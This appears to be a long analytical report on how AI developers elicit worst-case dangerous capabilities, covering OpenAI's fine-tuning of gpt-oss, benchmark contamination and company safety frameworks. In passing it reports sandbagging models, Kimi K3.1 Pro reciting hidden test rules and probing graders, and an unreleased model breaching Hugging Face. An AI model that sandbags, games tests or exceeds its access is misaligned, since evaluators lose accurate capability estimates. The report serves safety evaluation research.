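The changes that helped most in biology helped little in cybersecurity. The original model never refused the cyber tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. Even after training with a browser, the model did not try to use it 74% of the time, and browsing produced information that helped it make progress only 4% of the time.

The model usually failed because it wasted time on slow commands, made mistakes with its tools, ignored hints, or gave up too early on approaches that were working, rather than because it knew too little about hacking. Its original training had already covered at length the general skills needed to avoid these errors, so Wallace and colleagues were not surprised that training on 264 more challenges made little difference.

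This explanation fits the evidence, but it leaves open whether better training on those general skills would have helped. OpenAI tried several alternatives, including having the model learn from successful solutions by a precursor of o3 and having it propose several next steps and choose the best. None improved the score by more than four points. However, OpenAI describes its scaffolds as simple and cites other work in which agents did better by tracking progress and handing tasks to helpers.

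They also estimated what persistence alone could achieve, by fitting this equation to the results for different numbers of attempts:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

Here p is the chance of success on one attempt and k is the number of attempts. The exponent α accounts for a model's tendency to repeat its mistakes. If α is 1, the attempts are independent, and a lower α means each new attempt adds less. By this estimate, the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to reach 75% on the professional set.

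Wallace and colleagues think a well-funded group searching public code for flaws might be able to make many attempts on its own computers, but that needing many attempts would probably deter attackers trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

### From the scores to "below High"

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group made the final decision about risk after reviewing the tests by Wallace and colleagues, which were not meant to settle it. According to OpenAI's model card, the group concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High capability in biology or cybersecurity, even after robust fine-tuning with the company's own training software. The card also reports that the untuned model stayed below the indicative thresholds in all three areas of the framework.

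Much of the case is a comparison with o3. Tuned gpt-oss is on average no more capable than o3, and o3 is below High, so gpt-oss is below High. This was fairly convincing for cybersecurity in August 2025 because OpenAI considered o3 well below the threshold, which left some room for error if tuning had missed a moderate amount of ability.

The margin was much smaller in biology. A few weeks earlier, OpenAI had treated ChatGPT agent as High as a precaution. *Risky Business*, from the security nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), praises that decision. For gpt-oss, OpenAI instead claimed to have ruled out High capability, although an irreversible release arguably called for at least as much caution as a hosted product.

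METR describes o3 as close to the High threshold. It had beaten the expert baseline on three of OpenAI's four biology tests, all except ProtocolQA. One recommendation from the outside reviewers was to drop ProtocolQA from the criteria because it covers real troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI kept it because it provided a safety signal that nothing else did. Dropping it would have left only tests on which o3 had already beaten the expert baseline, making the comparison with o3 much less useful.

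Results on TroubleshootingBench later also supported the rule-out claim for biology, since o3 and tuned gpt-oss both scored below the experts. But this benchmark tests much the same skill as the earlier test, so the claim depends heavily on the assumption that a novice needs expert-level help with failed experiments.

Outsiders also can't check where OpenAI's High threshold lies. On the tacit-knowledge test, every model beat the 80th-percentile expert and none beat the experts' consensus, so whether they reached "expert level" depends on the choice of baseline. METR asked OpenAI for clear criteria and classed the request as high urgency. OpenAI replied that it decides by a holistic process, and later that it has internal thresholds registered in advance, which it did not share. Readers can verify that the tuned model trailed experts at troubleshooting, but not that this places it below High.

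The tuning may also have failed to bring out some of the model's ability. Wallace and colleagues describe their data as fairly small and incomplete. For example, the cyber set had many cryptography puzzles but no previously unknown flaws in real software. These gaps would make the tuned scores too low. Practice on the test task and OpenAI's engineering skill would raise the scores, but they can't make up for a kind of training that nobody tried.

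### The comparison with other open models

OpenAI's second argument, which did not depend on the High threshold, was that releasing gpt-oss would add little danger if other open-weight models were already about as capable. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, all from Chinese developers.

The tuned model was generally the most capable of the four in biology, but often only slightly. It was comparable to Kimi K2 on tacit knowledge and slightly better than DeepSeek on ProtocolQA. On Gryphon Free Response, all four were within the margin of error. On TroubleshootingBench, gpt-oss was significantly better than the others before and after tuning.

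OpenAI tuned only gpt-oss and gave the rivals no browser in its main tests, so the comparison lacked the equal preparation that train-before-test requires. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they underestimated the rivals' worst-case capabilities. This error mostly doesn't weaken their conclusion, because a rival that matches tuned gpt-oss without tuning would probably be ahead after tuning of its own. But where gpt-oss leads, the comparison can't show whether it has more underlying ability or was just better prepared.

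Wallace and colleagues also compared the models in more equal conditions, with gpt-oss untuned and without its browser. On most biology tests, at least one rival then scored about as well or better. These results don't establish how the models would compare after a misuser had tuned them. Applying the same biology training to the strongest rival would have tested this directly, but they say they did not have the capacity to tune every comparison model.

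Comparing a new model with existing ones has another weakness, which better tuning would not fix. Even if each release is only slightly more capable than the last, successive releases can eventually cross the threshold. Wallace and colleagues warn of this and recommend also considering the absolute level of risk. In biology, assessing that level again depends on o3 and the unpublished criteria.

### Outside review

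OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to review the method. They saw an early draft, details of the training data, and results from a trial of the same method on o4-mini. According to OpenAI's model card, the reviewers made 22 recommendations and the company acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 they had marked as urgent. The review led to the extra protocol training, the new troubleshooting test and the updated virology test.

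METR's review had a narrow scope. OpenAI accepted only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days using data it could obtain, which ruled out any large new effort to collect training examples. It also did not ask METR whether releasing the weights was a good idea. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account. METR says this did not change its conclusions, but OpenAI had it remove a reference to differences between the draft and the published paper.

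Outside researchers would find it hard to repeat the experiment. Wallace and colleagues withheld the tuned weights and described the training only in general terms, to avoid helping people misuse the model. An outside team would need its own reinforcement learning software and substitutes for OpenAI's unpublished datasets. If it got lower scores, it could not tell whether gpt-oss was weaker than reported or its own tuning was worse than OpenAI's. A clearly higher score, however, would show that OpenAI had missed something.

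### Later criticism and use of the method

The abstract of the 2026 conference version of *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* says the results led its authors to believe that the "net new harm" from releasing the model is limited, whereas the original abstract said the results had contributed to the decision to release it. The new wording is about added risk, where the evidence was stronger, though the abstract still notes that o3 is below High.

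*Can open weight models ever be safe*, from the European think tank CFG, criticises how release decisions are made, citing gpt-oss as a release that depended entirely on the developer's judgement, with no shared standard. It also reports that hundreds of versions of the model with refusals removed have appeared since the release. These versions support OpenAI's choice to test without refusals, but they are not evidence that anyone has matched OpenAI's training in biology or cybersecurity.

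In *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), the American AI company Thinking Machines Lab describes a similar study, in which it fine-tuned its open-weight Inkling models to bring out their worst-case capabilities. It combined this study with its own safety tests and testing by four outside organisations, and concluded that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. Like OpenAI, it compared its models with what people could already download, but it also considered whether Inkling would make harmful abilities easier to use, which benchmark scores may not show.

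*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) calls worst-case testing under adversarial fine-tuning a necessary step before an open-weight release. This proposed standard, developed jointly by the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI and the developer Z.AI, judges a model by what a well-resourced actor could extract from the weights. It recommends lower capability thresholds for open models than for hosted ones. Under that rule, matching a hosted model just below High would not be enough to justify an open release, and gpt-oss scored at roughly that level on SecureBio's four tests.

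Developers who repeat OpenAI's experiment now will also need harder tests. When SecureBio assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026, the model exceeded every expert score on SecureBio's fixed question sets. If an open-weight model did as well, its developer could not use those sets to support a rule-out claim, however carefully it had tuned the model.

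## Scores of released models that were trained on a benchmark

OpenAI controlled the training of gpt-oss, so it could test the model before and after tuning. Published scores usually don't allow that comparison. Outsiders learn only after the developer announces a result, or never, that the training included the benchmark's practice examples or its actual questions, and nobody tests a matching version trained without them. The best-known case involves abstract puzzles unrelated to danger, but the same thing could happen with a proxy benchmark.

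### OpenAI's o3 on ARC-AGI-1

Each puzzle in ARC-AGI-1 shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Because the rules vary from puzzle to puzzle, memorising old answers should not help much with new ones. ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the benchmark, publishes a training set of 400 puzzles and scores models on a "semi-private" set of 100. The second set is not fully private because testing a company's hosted model means sending that company the questions.

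In December 2024, ARC Prize tested an unreleased version of o3, now known as o3-preview. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that the model scored 75.7% with six attempts at each puzzle and 87.5% with 1,024 attempts, which took about 172 times as much computation. GPT-3 had scored 0% in 2020, and GPT-4o had scored 5% in 2024.

ARC Prize noted alongside these results that OpenAI had trained the model on 75% of the public training set, or about 300 puzzles, and had shared no further details. ARC Prize had not tested a version without that training, so it did not know how much of the score was due to it.

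François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI benchmark, described o3 as adapted to it through its training set. An OpenAI employee replied that the model was fully general, that the puzzles were "a tiny fraction of the broader o3 train distribution", and that OpenAI had done no extra fine-tuning for them on the final version.

That reply suggests the puzzles were part of o3's general training, not a separate round of task-specific tuning, but it doesn't show that their effect was small. A single demonstration unlocked the hidden ability of some password-locked models, and reinforcement learning can reuse the same 300 puzzles many times.

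Mixing practice examples into general training also makes their effect harder to measure. A developer that tunes a finished model can still test the untuned version. If the examples went in earlier, the developer may have to repeat much of the training without them to get a fair comparison.

### Why the released o3 scored lower

OpenAI released o3 to the public in April 2025. On the same semi-private set, it scored 41% at its low reasoning setting and 53% at medium, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025). At medium it answered only 93 of the 100 puzzles, and ARC Prize counted the other seven as wrong. Had it answered those too, it could have scored at most 60%. At the high setting it answered only 37 puzzles and got 82% of them right. ARC Prize left that result off its leaderboard because it covered too few puzzles. The 82% is probably also too high, since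 the puzzles o3 failed to answer tended to be harder.

It is tempting to treat the fall from 75.7% to 53% as the effect of removing the training puzzles. But ARC Prize lists five differences between the versions:

- The released o3 was a different model from o3-preview.
- It could take images as input, while o3-preview handled only text.
- It had less computation available for answering.
- OpenAI had not trained it directly on ARC-AGI, although ARC Prize thought some indirect exposure was likely because the puzzles were public.
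- OpenAI had fine-tuned it for chat and other product uses.

The drop of about 23 points is too large to be chance alone, since the margin of error on the difference between two such scores is about 13 points either way. Any of the five changes could have contributed. Computation clearly mattered, because o3-preview gained 12 points from its larger budget and the released o3 gained 12 between its low and medium settings. The released o3 was also probably exposed to the benchmark indirectly, so it can't serve as a fully untuned comparison.

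ARC Prize's accounts of the training data also differ slightly. In April it wrote that o3-preview's training had included 75% of "the ARC-AGI-1 dataset", which could be read as including puzzles meant for testing. Its December account limits this to the public training set and agrees with what Chollet and the OpenAI employee wrote at the time.

### A legitimate score and an unequal comparison

Chollet defended the result by saying that the public training set exists to be trained on. OpenAI trained the model on it, and ARC Prize scored the model on different puzzles. Entrants in ARC Prize's own competition also prepared their systems for this kind of puzzle, and ARC Prize reported that a large combination of those systems could reach 81% on another private set.

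The objection is to ARC Prize's comparison of the score with GPT-4o's 5%. ARC Prize called the difference a step change in ability, but there is no sign that GPT-4o had received the same task-specific training. The gap therefore reflects this training and more attempts as well as a better model. In the equal-tuning experiments, task-specific training accounted for nearly all of the newer models' lead on GSM8K.

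Both points are correct. The released o3 scored eight to ten times as high as GPT-4o without direct training on the puzzles, so most of the improvement over GPT-4o probably came from something other than those 300 puzzles. How much the puzzles added to o3-preview's score is still unknown.

Suppose ARC-AGI-1 had been a proxy benchmark with an indicative threshold of 60%. The score of o3-preview would not have supported a rule-in claim about the released o3, which was a different model. But the released model's 53% would have been weak grounds for ruling the ability out, because the evaluators had no reliable score at the high setting and had not tested the model with as much computation as the preview used. Anyone who obtained the weights could also have trained the model on the public puzzles.

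As of late 2026, ARC-AGI-1 is no longer a useful measure of the strongest models. ARC Prize already described it as close to saturated in December 2024, and introduced the harder ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. The released o3 scored below 3% on ARC-AGI-2, but o3 is an early-2025 model, and its score does not indicate what current models can do.

### Altering familiar tasks

OpenAI disclosed that o3-preview had been trained on the benchmark. When a developer discloses nothing, outsiders have to look for signs of such training in the model's behaviour. For instance, they can change the details of a familiar task and see whether the model still succeeds.

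Gavin Lo and Justin Lo did this in October 2026 with MaxxBench. They took 89 programming tasks from the DeepSWE benchmark, changed each task's requirements or starting code (for example, by requiring lowercase file names), and updated the tests to match. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, a November 2026 paper from Xinxu AI and the research group GAIR, repeated the comparison with two Chinese models.

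| Model | Original tasks | Altered tasks | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 75.8% | 62.5% | 13.3 points |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 83.8% | 68.0% | 15.8 points |

The paper suggests that the models may have overfitted to the original benchmark, DeepSWE, despite precautions in its design. According to the research group Epoch AI, DeepSWE's creators wrote its tasks from scratch to limit contamination.

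However, the altered tasks may simply be harder. Even small repairs to a test can change scores a great deal. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) found this with Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of tasks that AI agents carry out through a computer's command line. Repairs changed the average pass rates on two tasks for reasons unrelated to what the models remembered. One rose from 5% to 80%, and the other fell from 53.3% to 36.7% because the faulty version had accepted wrong answers.

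The two models' scores fell by similar amounts on MaxxBench. This may be because both models had equal exposure to the original tasks, or because the new versions are harder for all models. With 89 tasks, the margin of error on each fall is up to about 13 points, so the 2.5-point difference between them could easily be chance.

An evaluator could separate these explanations with a reference model that finished training before the original tasks were published:

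effect of familiarity ≈ fall in the tested model's score − fall in the reference model's score

If the tested model's score fell by 15 points and the reference model's by 10, only about 5 points of the tested model's drop would suggest familiarity with the original tasks. The reference model would have to do fairly well on those tasks, since a score close to zero can't fall much further.

### Hidden test rules in Kimi K3.1 Pro

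A fall in scores can't show whether a model practised on similar tasks or saw the test itself. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* calls the first "benchmaxxing", which is close to training on the test task, and the second "benchleaking", a form of contamination. To detect benchleaking, its researchers checked whether a model knew things that only the test contained.

The main subject was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) describes it as a further-trained version of Kimi K3, which came out in July. K3 is a useful comparison because a habit that appears in K3.1 Pro but not in K3 probably came from the later training.

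The benchmark was Terminal-Bench 4.0. *K3.1 Pro让了一只手，仍吊打GPT-6 Astra* (2026), an article from the Chinese outlet 字母榜, reports that Moonshot put K3.1 Pro's score at 65.7%, while the testing firm Artificial Analysis measured 67%, the highest it had recorded.

Each Terminal-Bench task comes with hidden tests that check the finished work. In a report published on 3 November, Joachim Schaeffer and Tilman Räuker found that K3.1 Pro stated rules from those hidden tests as though they were part of its instructions in 23.3% of its attempts, while K3 never did. When the researchers edited a task file to contradict one of these rules, K3.1 Pro kept following the old rule.

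*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeated the experiment with one attempt per task. While solving 63 tasks normally, K3.1 Pro stated apparent hidden rules on 9 and K3 on 1. If both models were equally prone to this, chance would produce a split that uneven only about 2% of the time. The researchers also wrote the opening of each model's reasoning, asking it to list its instructions. K3.1 Pro then stated apparent hidden rules on 34 of 66 tasks, and K3 on 6.

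In one task, K3.1 Pro had to harmonise a melody in the style of a Bach chorale. The instructions gave no limits on how high or low each voice could go, but the model listed all four vocal ranges that the hidden test checked. In another task, it had a physical reason to include an extra step in a calculation but left the step out because it misread its instructions as prohibiting it. Its answer still fell within the range the hidden test accepted.

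Some of these cases could be good guesses, since music textbooks give standard vocal ranges. For that reason, and because an automatic judge counted the cases, the paper calls them "candidates". Kimi models also put a lot of effort into guessing what a test requires. LatchBio's *Surfacing Benchmark-Maxxing in Kimi-K3* searched 2,544 of K3's attempts at biology tasks and found that about 61% referred to a grader, a reference solution or how the test had been made. K3 did this even when LatchBio had removed every mention of being tested.

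But if guessing were the whole explanation, K3 should have stated many hidden rules too, and it did so on only one of 63 tasks. K3.1 Pro also kept following a rule that the task contradicted. Together, these results make some exposure to the tests during the later training the likelier explanation. They don't show how any exposure happened or whether Moonshot intended it.

The persistence also complicates altered-task tests. A model that keeps applying an old rule may fail an altered task it could otherwise solve. Its score would then be too low, and a developer that used that score for a rule-out claim could miss a real ability.

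### Test questions in pretraining data

The paper's clearest evidence of contamination comes from base models, which researchers commonly test by giving them a few solved examples followed by a new question. The paper let four models keep writing after they had answered, and checked whether the extra text reproduced other questions from the same test. A match counted only if the model wrote out the complete question, any answer options and the correct answer, none of which had appeared in its prompt.

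Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96.3% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, including the reference solutions. It even copied a spelling mistake in one solution. It also reproduced 80.1% of GSM8K and 34.6% of GPQA, whose biology questions OpenAI used to tune gpt-oss. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Base reproduced 73.8% of HumanEval, while the models from DeepSeek and Tencent reproduced less than 10%.

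A match doesn't always prove that a model was exposed to the benchmark. All four models reproduced 13% to 14% of WinoGrande, but that test consists of paired sentences that differ by one word, so a model given one can often produce the other.

To find out how much the scores depended on leaked questions, the researchers calculated what they call an Anti-Hack score:

Anti-Hack score = correct answers to questions the model did not reproduce / all questions

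| Base model | Original average | Anti-Hack average |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 77.95 | 76.48 |
| Hy3-preview (Tencent) | 79.86 | 78.55 |
| MiMo-V2.5 (Xiaomi) | 80.01 | 75.03 |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash (Baidu) | 85.17 | 68.55 |

ERNIE dropped from first place to last, but the Anti-Hack score is deliberately pessimistic. It gives no credit for reproduced questions, even those the model could have solved by itself. ERNIE's HumanEval score fell from 100% to 3.66% because only six of the 164 problems could still earn credit, and it had solved all six. On GSM8K, the published figures imply that it answered about 92% of the reproduced questions correctly and about 86% of the others.

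That gap is surprisingly small. ERNIE may have been able to solve many of the reproduced problems anyway, or the remaining problems may also have been in its training data, undetected by the method. A fresh set of questions would distinguish these explanations much better than either score. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) recommends that leaderboards publish leakage checks and a second score on any cleaner subset, which would at least alert readers to the problem.

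### How undisclosed exposure affects a threshold claim

When a developer discloses that it tuned a model on a training split, readers know the score is tuned, and the test questions are still new to the model. If exposure to the benchmark is undisclosed, readers may mistake an extensively trained model's score for an untuned one, and some of the answers may be memorised. A memorised answer to a published troubleshooting question is of little use to someone whose experiment has failed in a different way.

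A simple model shows the size of the effect. Suppose a model recalls the answers to a share *c* of the questions, always correctly, and would otherwise answer a share *a* correctly. Its expected score is

s = c + (1 − c) × a

If a model's true success rate is 50% and it recalls the answers to 20% of the questions, it scores 60%. If the indicative threshold were 60%, the developer might wrongly conclude that the model had reached the corresponding level of danger. The calculation assumes that the recalled questions are no easier or harder than the rest.

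Recalling benchmark answers normally raises a model's score, so contamination mainly weakens rule-in claims, which say that a model has reached a capability threshold. If a contaminated model still scores below the threshold, contamination doesn't weaken the rule-out claim that it falls short, although poor elicitation still could. The greater risk is that a developer attributes a high score to contamination and subtracts enough points to bring the model under the threshold. Before relying on a lower figure, the developer should test the model on new tasks of similar difficulty, with as much elicitation as a misuser could manage.

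Contamination can also make a release look safer than it is when the developer's safety argument compares the model with others. OpenAI argued that gpt-oss would add little danger, partly because rival open models scored about as well. If memorised answers had raised the rivals' scores, the danger added by gpt-oss would have looked smaller than it was. Nothing indicates that this happened, and the unpublished questions in TroubleshootingBench helped guard against it.

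Contamination has affected benchmarks that OpenAI uses to track capabilities covered by its safety framework. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* described that widely used programming benchmark as increasingly contaminated and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. By July, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were broken, and warned that flawed tests can misrepresent a safety case. Broken tasks can raise or lower a score, so a developer that replaces a contaminated benchmark also needs to check that the new one marks answers correctly.

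## What company safety frameworks say about tuned models

A developer that promises to act when a model reaches a capability threshold must choose which version of the model to test. It could test the version it plans to release, a helpful-only version, or one it has tuned on the dangerous task, and the scores may differ enough to change whether it acts. OpenAI gave different answers to this question in 2023, 2025 and 2026.

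### OpenAI's promise of 2023

OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework, a beta, in December 2023. In it, OpenAI (2023) promised to test for the "worst known case" in each area of risk. It would test base models with prompts written to get the most out of them, as well as "fine-tuned versions designed for the particular misuse vector" without any safeguards. OpenAI would therefore tune a model one way for biology tests and another way for hacking tests.

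The promise covered both hosted models and any whose weights OpenAI might publish. OpenAI gave tuning as one reason for tracking each area of risk separately, because tuning may bring out more ability in one field than in another.

OpenAI also planned to repeat the tests often enough to catch any significant change, including whenever a model's effective compute more than doubled. Effective compute is the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in method. Later research supports frequent testing, because Snell and colleagues could forecast only a short way ahead by tuning weaker models.

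However, OpenAI did not specify how much tuning it would do, on what data, or whose resources it would try to match. Either tuning on 20 examples or a million-dollar reinforcement learning run would have kept the promise. Without knowing how OpenAI had tuned the model, an outsider could have concluded very little from a low score.

### The 2025 version and attackers' access

In the second version of its Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, OpenAI aims to approximate what the adversary in its threat model could get the model to do once it is released. OpenAI tests with the most capable settings, a version of the model that almost never refuses, and the best scaffolds available. It mentions tuning for the dangerous task only as an example of how testing should depend on attackers' access: "doing finetuning if the weights will be released".

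*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* grades developers' elicitation by a similar standard. The rule is also reasonable for many hosted models, since people who can only prompt a model mostly can't teach it new skills. OpenAI followed the rule four months later, when it tuned gpt-oss before publishing the weights.

But a thief can also steal weights that a developer never meant to release. OpenAI's framework requires its High standard of security once a model reaches the High threshold. If an untuned test puts a hosted model just below that threshold, the framework does not require OpenAI to protect the weights to that standard, even though a thief could do the tuning that OpenAI left out. The rule-out claim depends on the weights being secure, but it removes the requirement to secure them. OpenAI may protect such a model just as well in practice, particularly if it already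 has the controls in place for other models.

Fine-tuning services are a less serious gap. OpenAI says that letting customers fine-tune a model can require a new assessment if the old one no longer reasonably applies. The general rule about attackers' access implies that this assessment should include the kinds of tuning customers could do, although OpenAI's example mentions only released weights. OpenAI also says it could restrict fine-tuning access to trusted users, which would reduce the amount of tuning it needed to simulate.

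According to a footnote, models that OpenAI itself fine-tunes, distils or compresses from a model it has already found to be below High will ordinarily need no further safety measures unless there is reason to believe that their capability has increased significantly. That seems sensible for a model tuned to answer billing questions, but much less reassuring for one tuned on laboratory work, because OpenAI would need to test the tuned version to know how much capability the training had added. Even a small amount of training can change a score substantially, as Taylor and colleagues found with their sandbagging models.

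Another part of the framework could require tuning even for a hosted model. OpenAI lists sandbagging as a "research category", a risk it is still learning to measure. Its potential response is to use elicitation that overcomes the sandbagging, or to rely on a conservative upper bound on the model's score without it. Taylor and colleagues recommend training on the test task itself to overcome sandbagging. But the framework doesn't commit OpenAI to checking every model for sandbagging, so this part might never apply.

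### Adler's objection

*OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reports that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, publicly criticised OpenAI for no longer requiring safety tests of fine-tuned models and accused it of "quietly reducing its safety commitments". Adler was still happy overall that the company had updated the framework, and pointed out that it hadn't strictly been required to.

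Their article includes comments from several other critics but no reply from OpenAI on this point. In its list of changes in the 2025 framework, OpenAI describes the new passage on elicitation as providing "more detail" but does not mention that it removed the general promise to test tuned versions.

Adler is right that OpenAI narrowed its commitment, and "quietly" is fair because the change is missing from the list. But OpenAI did not drop tuning entirely, since it kept the example about released weights. The change mainly affects hosted models. The reasons to tune those models for specific tasks are that their weights could be stolen, they might be sandbagging, users could fine-tune them through a service, and better prompts could later draw out the same ability.

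How much the change mattered in practice depends on whether OpenAI had been keeping the old promise. In *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*, written while the 2023 promise still stood, Adler called it "truly laudable" and the strongest commitment any company had made, but could not tell from OpenAI's public reports whether the company was following through. AI Lab Watch, a project that monitors AI companies' safety practices, asserts in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that OpenAI had ignored the fine-tuning part of the promise. The 2025 version removed a promise that outsiders could have held OpenAI to, but if AI Lab Watch is correct, it also brought the text closer to what the company was already doing.

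Adler argued that every leading developer should train and test versions of its models specialised in dangerous tasks, such as designing new biological weapons, because developers would otherwise underestimate what their models could do. Adler also proposed intermediate improvements for companies unwilling or unable to go that far.

One commenter on the post objected that the most capable version of a model doesn't yet exist when the model is released, because people later fine-tune it and build better scaffolds for it. The reply was that this is true, but that companies sometimes already have a version specialised in a particular field and don't seem to test that either. Such versions are now also products. OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Cyber, a model for cybersecurity work, in November 2026, according to its *Safety* news page.

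The objection is a good reason to keep a safety margin, since developers can't test scaffolds that don't exist yet. It is a weaker reason to skip tuning, because tuning today's model with today's methods leaves less for the margin to cover.

### A lower bound and a rule-out claim

In its 2025 framework, OpenAI describes the result of any one-time elicitation effort as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what may emerge in real use. This describes a test score correctly, but AI Lab Watch objects that a lower bound is not enough, because the purpose of testing for dangerous capabilities is to find an upper bound. A model that scores below the threshold could still have a true ability above it.

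AI Lab Watch proposes adding a "safety buffer" to the measured result, meaning a conservative estimate of how much better elicitation, and perhaps better tests, would raise it. A developer could then make a rule-out claim only if

s + m < T

where s is the best score it obtained, m is the buffer, and T is the score that would indicate the capability threshold. If T is 60% and the model scores 45%, the claim survives any buffer smaller than 15 points.

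The difficulty is choosing m. In the invented troubleshooting example, tuning raised the score by 23 points, so a buffer of 15 would have been too small. Real gains from tuning or a new scaffold have sometimes been larger. If a developer made its buffer large enough to cover such gains without further testing, it could hardly ever rule anything out. If it tunes the model first, it can measure part of the unknown gain and justify a smaller buffer.

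OpenAI writes that it takes the uncertainty into account, watches for new elicitation techniques, and reassesses its tests as needed. It might also have set its indicative thresholds low enough to include a buffer. But it doesn't give a size for a buffer or a method for setting one, so readers can't check whether a particular low score was low enough. AI Lab Watch's criticism of the 2025 text is sound on this point.

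The threshold is also vague, which makes T hard to set. AI Lab Watch points out that OpenAI does not specify whether a model reaches the High level in biology by enabling 0.01% of novices to make a weapon or only by enabling all of them. The first reading could correspond to a far lower score than the second, and a buffer for better elicitation does not resolve the ambiguity.

A buffer would also give developers more time for testing. AI Lab Watch says that OpenAI has sometimes rushed its tests to avoid delaying a release. With a large enough buffer, a developer could instead rely on careful tests of an earlier version. This would leave time for task-specific tuning, which takes longer than running a finished set of questions.

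### The 2026 governance framework

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how the company meets its legal obligations in California and the European Union. It does not replace the earlier Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2026) described in the announcement as still "the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks.

The new document has three risk tiers, and the top two have nearly the same biology definitions as High and Critical. OpenAI again treats a one-time elicitation result as a lower bound. It also promises to apply "appropriate safety margins" when deciding whether to accept a risk, an idea that AI Lab Watch had found missing a year earlier.

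The example it gives is a precaution that doesn't specify a number. OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence that the model had. This requires the developer to show that the model has not crossed the threshold, which is appropriate if missing a dangerous ability is worse than a false alarm. But the precaution only helps when the developer already has doubts. If an untuned model scores comfortably low because it was unfamiliar with the format, the developer may believe it has ruled the ability out and not apply the precaution.

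OpenAI also writes that low scores on some tests can help show that a model hasn't reached a threshold, although high scores don't necessarily mean that it has, as in the STREAM example. A low score is stronger evidence the harder the testers tried to raise it, but the document doesn't mention testing fine-tuned versions or specify a low-refusal version.

| OpenAI text | Version to test | Tuning for the dangerous task | Allowance for missed ability |
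|---|---|---|---|
| Preparedness Framework beta, December 2023 | Base models and tuned versions, without safeguards | In each area of risk | Forecasts of future risk |
| Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | A version with almost no refusals, at the strongest settings | If the weights will be released | Scores count as a lower bound, with no stated margin |
| Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 | Not specified | Not mentioned | Scores count as a lower bound, with margins of unstated size |

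OpenAI describes the two frameworks as working together, so the absence of the older one's rule for open weights from the newer one doesn't cancel it. The text published for the European Union is also only a summary of a longer document, which may contain more detail. Still, the framework that OpenAI publishes to meet legal requirements doesn't include the rule about tuning, which appears in the one it writes for its own purposes.

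Under the governance framework, OpenAI may update its report on a model if further training materially changes what the model can do, and it will check every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating. These checks could detect the effects of OpenAI's own tuning, but the effects of an outsider's tuning of published weights would be harder to detect.

### When OpenAI could not rule out a threshold

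OpenAI applied its precaution in August 2026, after a few days of tests on a model called Astra. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that OpenAI could not rule out the Critical level in cybersecurity, based on internal tests and expert assessments. The company tightened security around the model, began monitoring all uses of it as an agent, and paused internal work that did not yet meet the new requirements. On 1 September, *Path to Astra* reported that OpenAI had concluded from further testing that Astra met the Critical threshold.

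Waiting for a rule-in claim would have delayed those measures by more than three weeks, so the precaution was useful. The announcement does not mention task-specific tuning, and this decision probably didn't need it. If an untuned model already shows signs of reaching a threshold, a higher tuned score would not change what the developer has to do. Tuning is most likely to change a decision when the untuned score looks safe, such as when a small open-weight model is tested against the High threshold, or a much stronger one against Critical in biology.

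The definition of the Critical cyber threshold may also have made tuning seem less relevant. In the 2025 framework, OpenAI defines the threshold partly by what a "tool-augmented model" can do, so a model that succeeds only with the right software still counts. The definition doesn't mention models that succeed only after tuning. On Harding and Sharadin's account, tuning produces a new model, so a developer could argue that the original remains below the threshold. Even so, the risk would remain if anyone could download the original model's weights and tune it themselves.

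In April 2025, OpenAI expected to update the framework again before any model reached Critical. Instead, it applied the existing text to Astra and announced a revision while testing continued. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI promises to develop the framework to bring together monitoring, alignment and security during training as well as after release. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) links the rewrite to Astra and to another unreleased OpenAI model's breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's announcement does not address tuning models before capability tests.

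OpenAI still linked to the April 2025 version when it classified Astra as Critical. Its safety posts from 7 October to 9 November include no replacement, and its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), from 17 November, still assesses models against High and Critical levels. OpenAI could use the revision to restore a tuning requirement for hosted models, at least for those whose untuned scores are close to a threshold.

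### Other developers' approaches

Anthropic dealt with stolen weights more directly in version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (May 2025). It committed to assume that theft and jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's refusals) were possible, and therefore to test models without the safety training that might hide their abilities. It would also consider how much a realistic attacker could gain from scaffolding, fine-tuning and expert prompting. Unlike OpenAI's rule, this applied whether or not Anthropic planned to release the weights.

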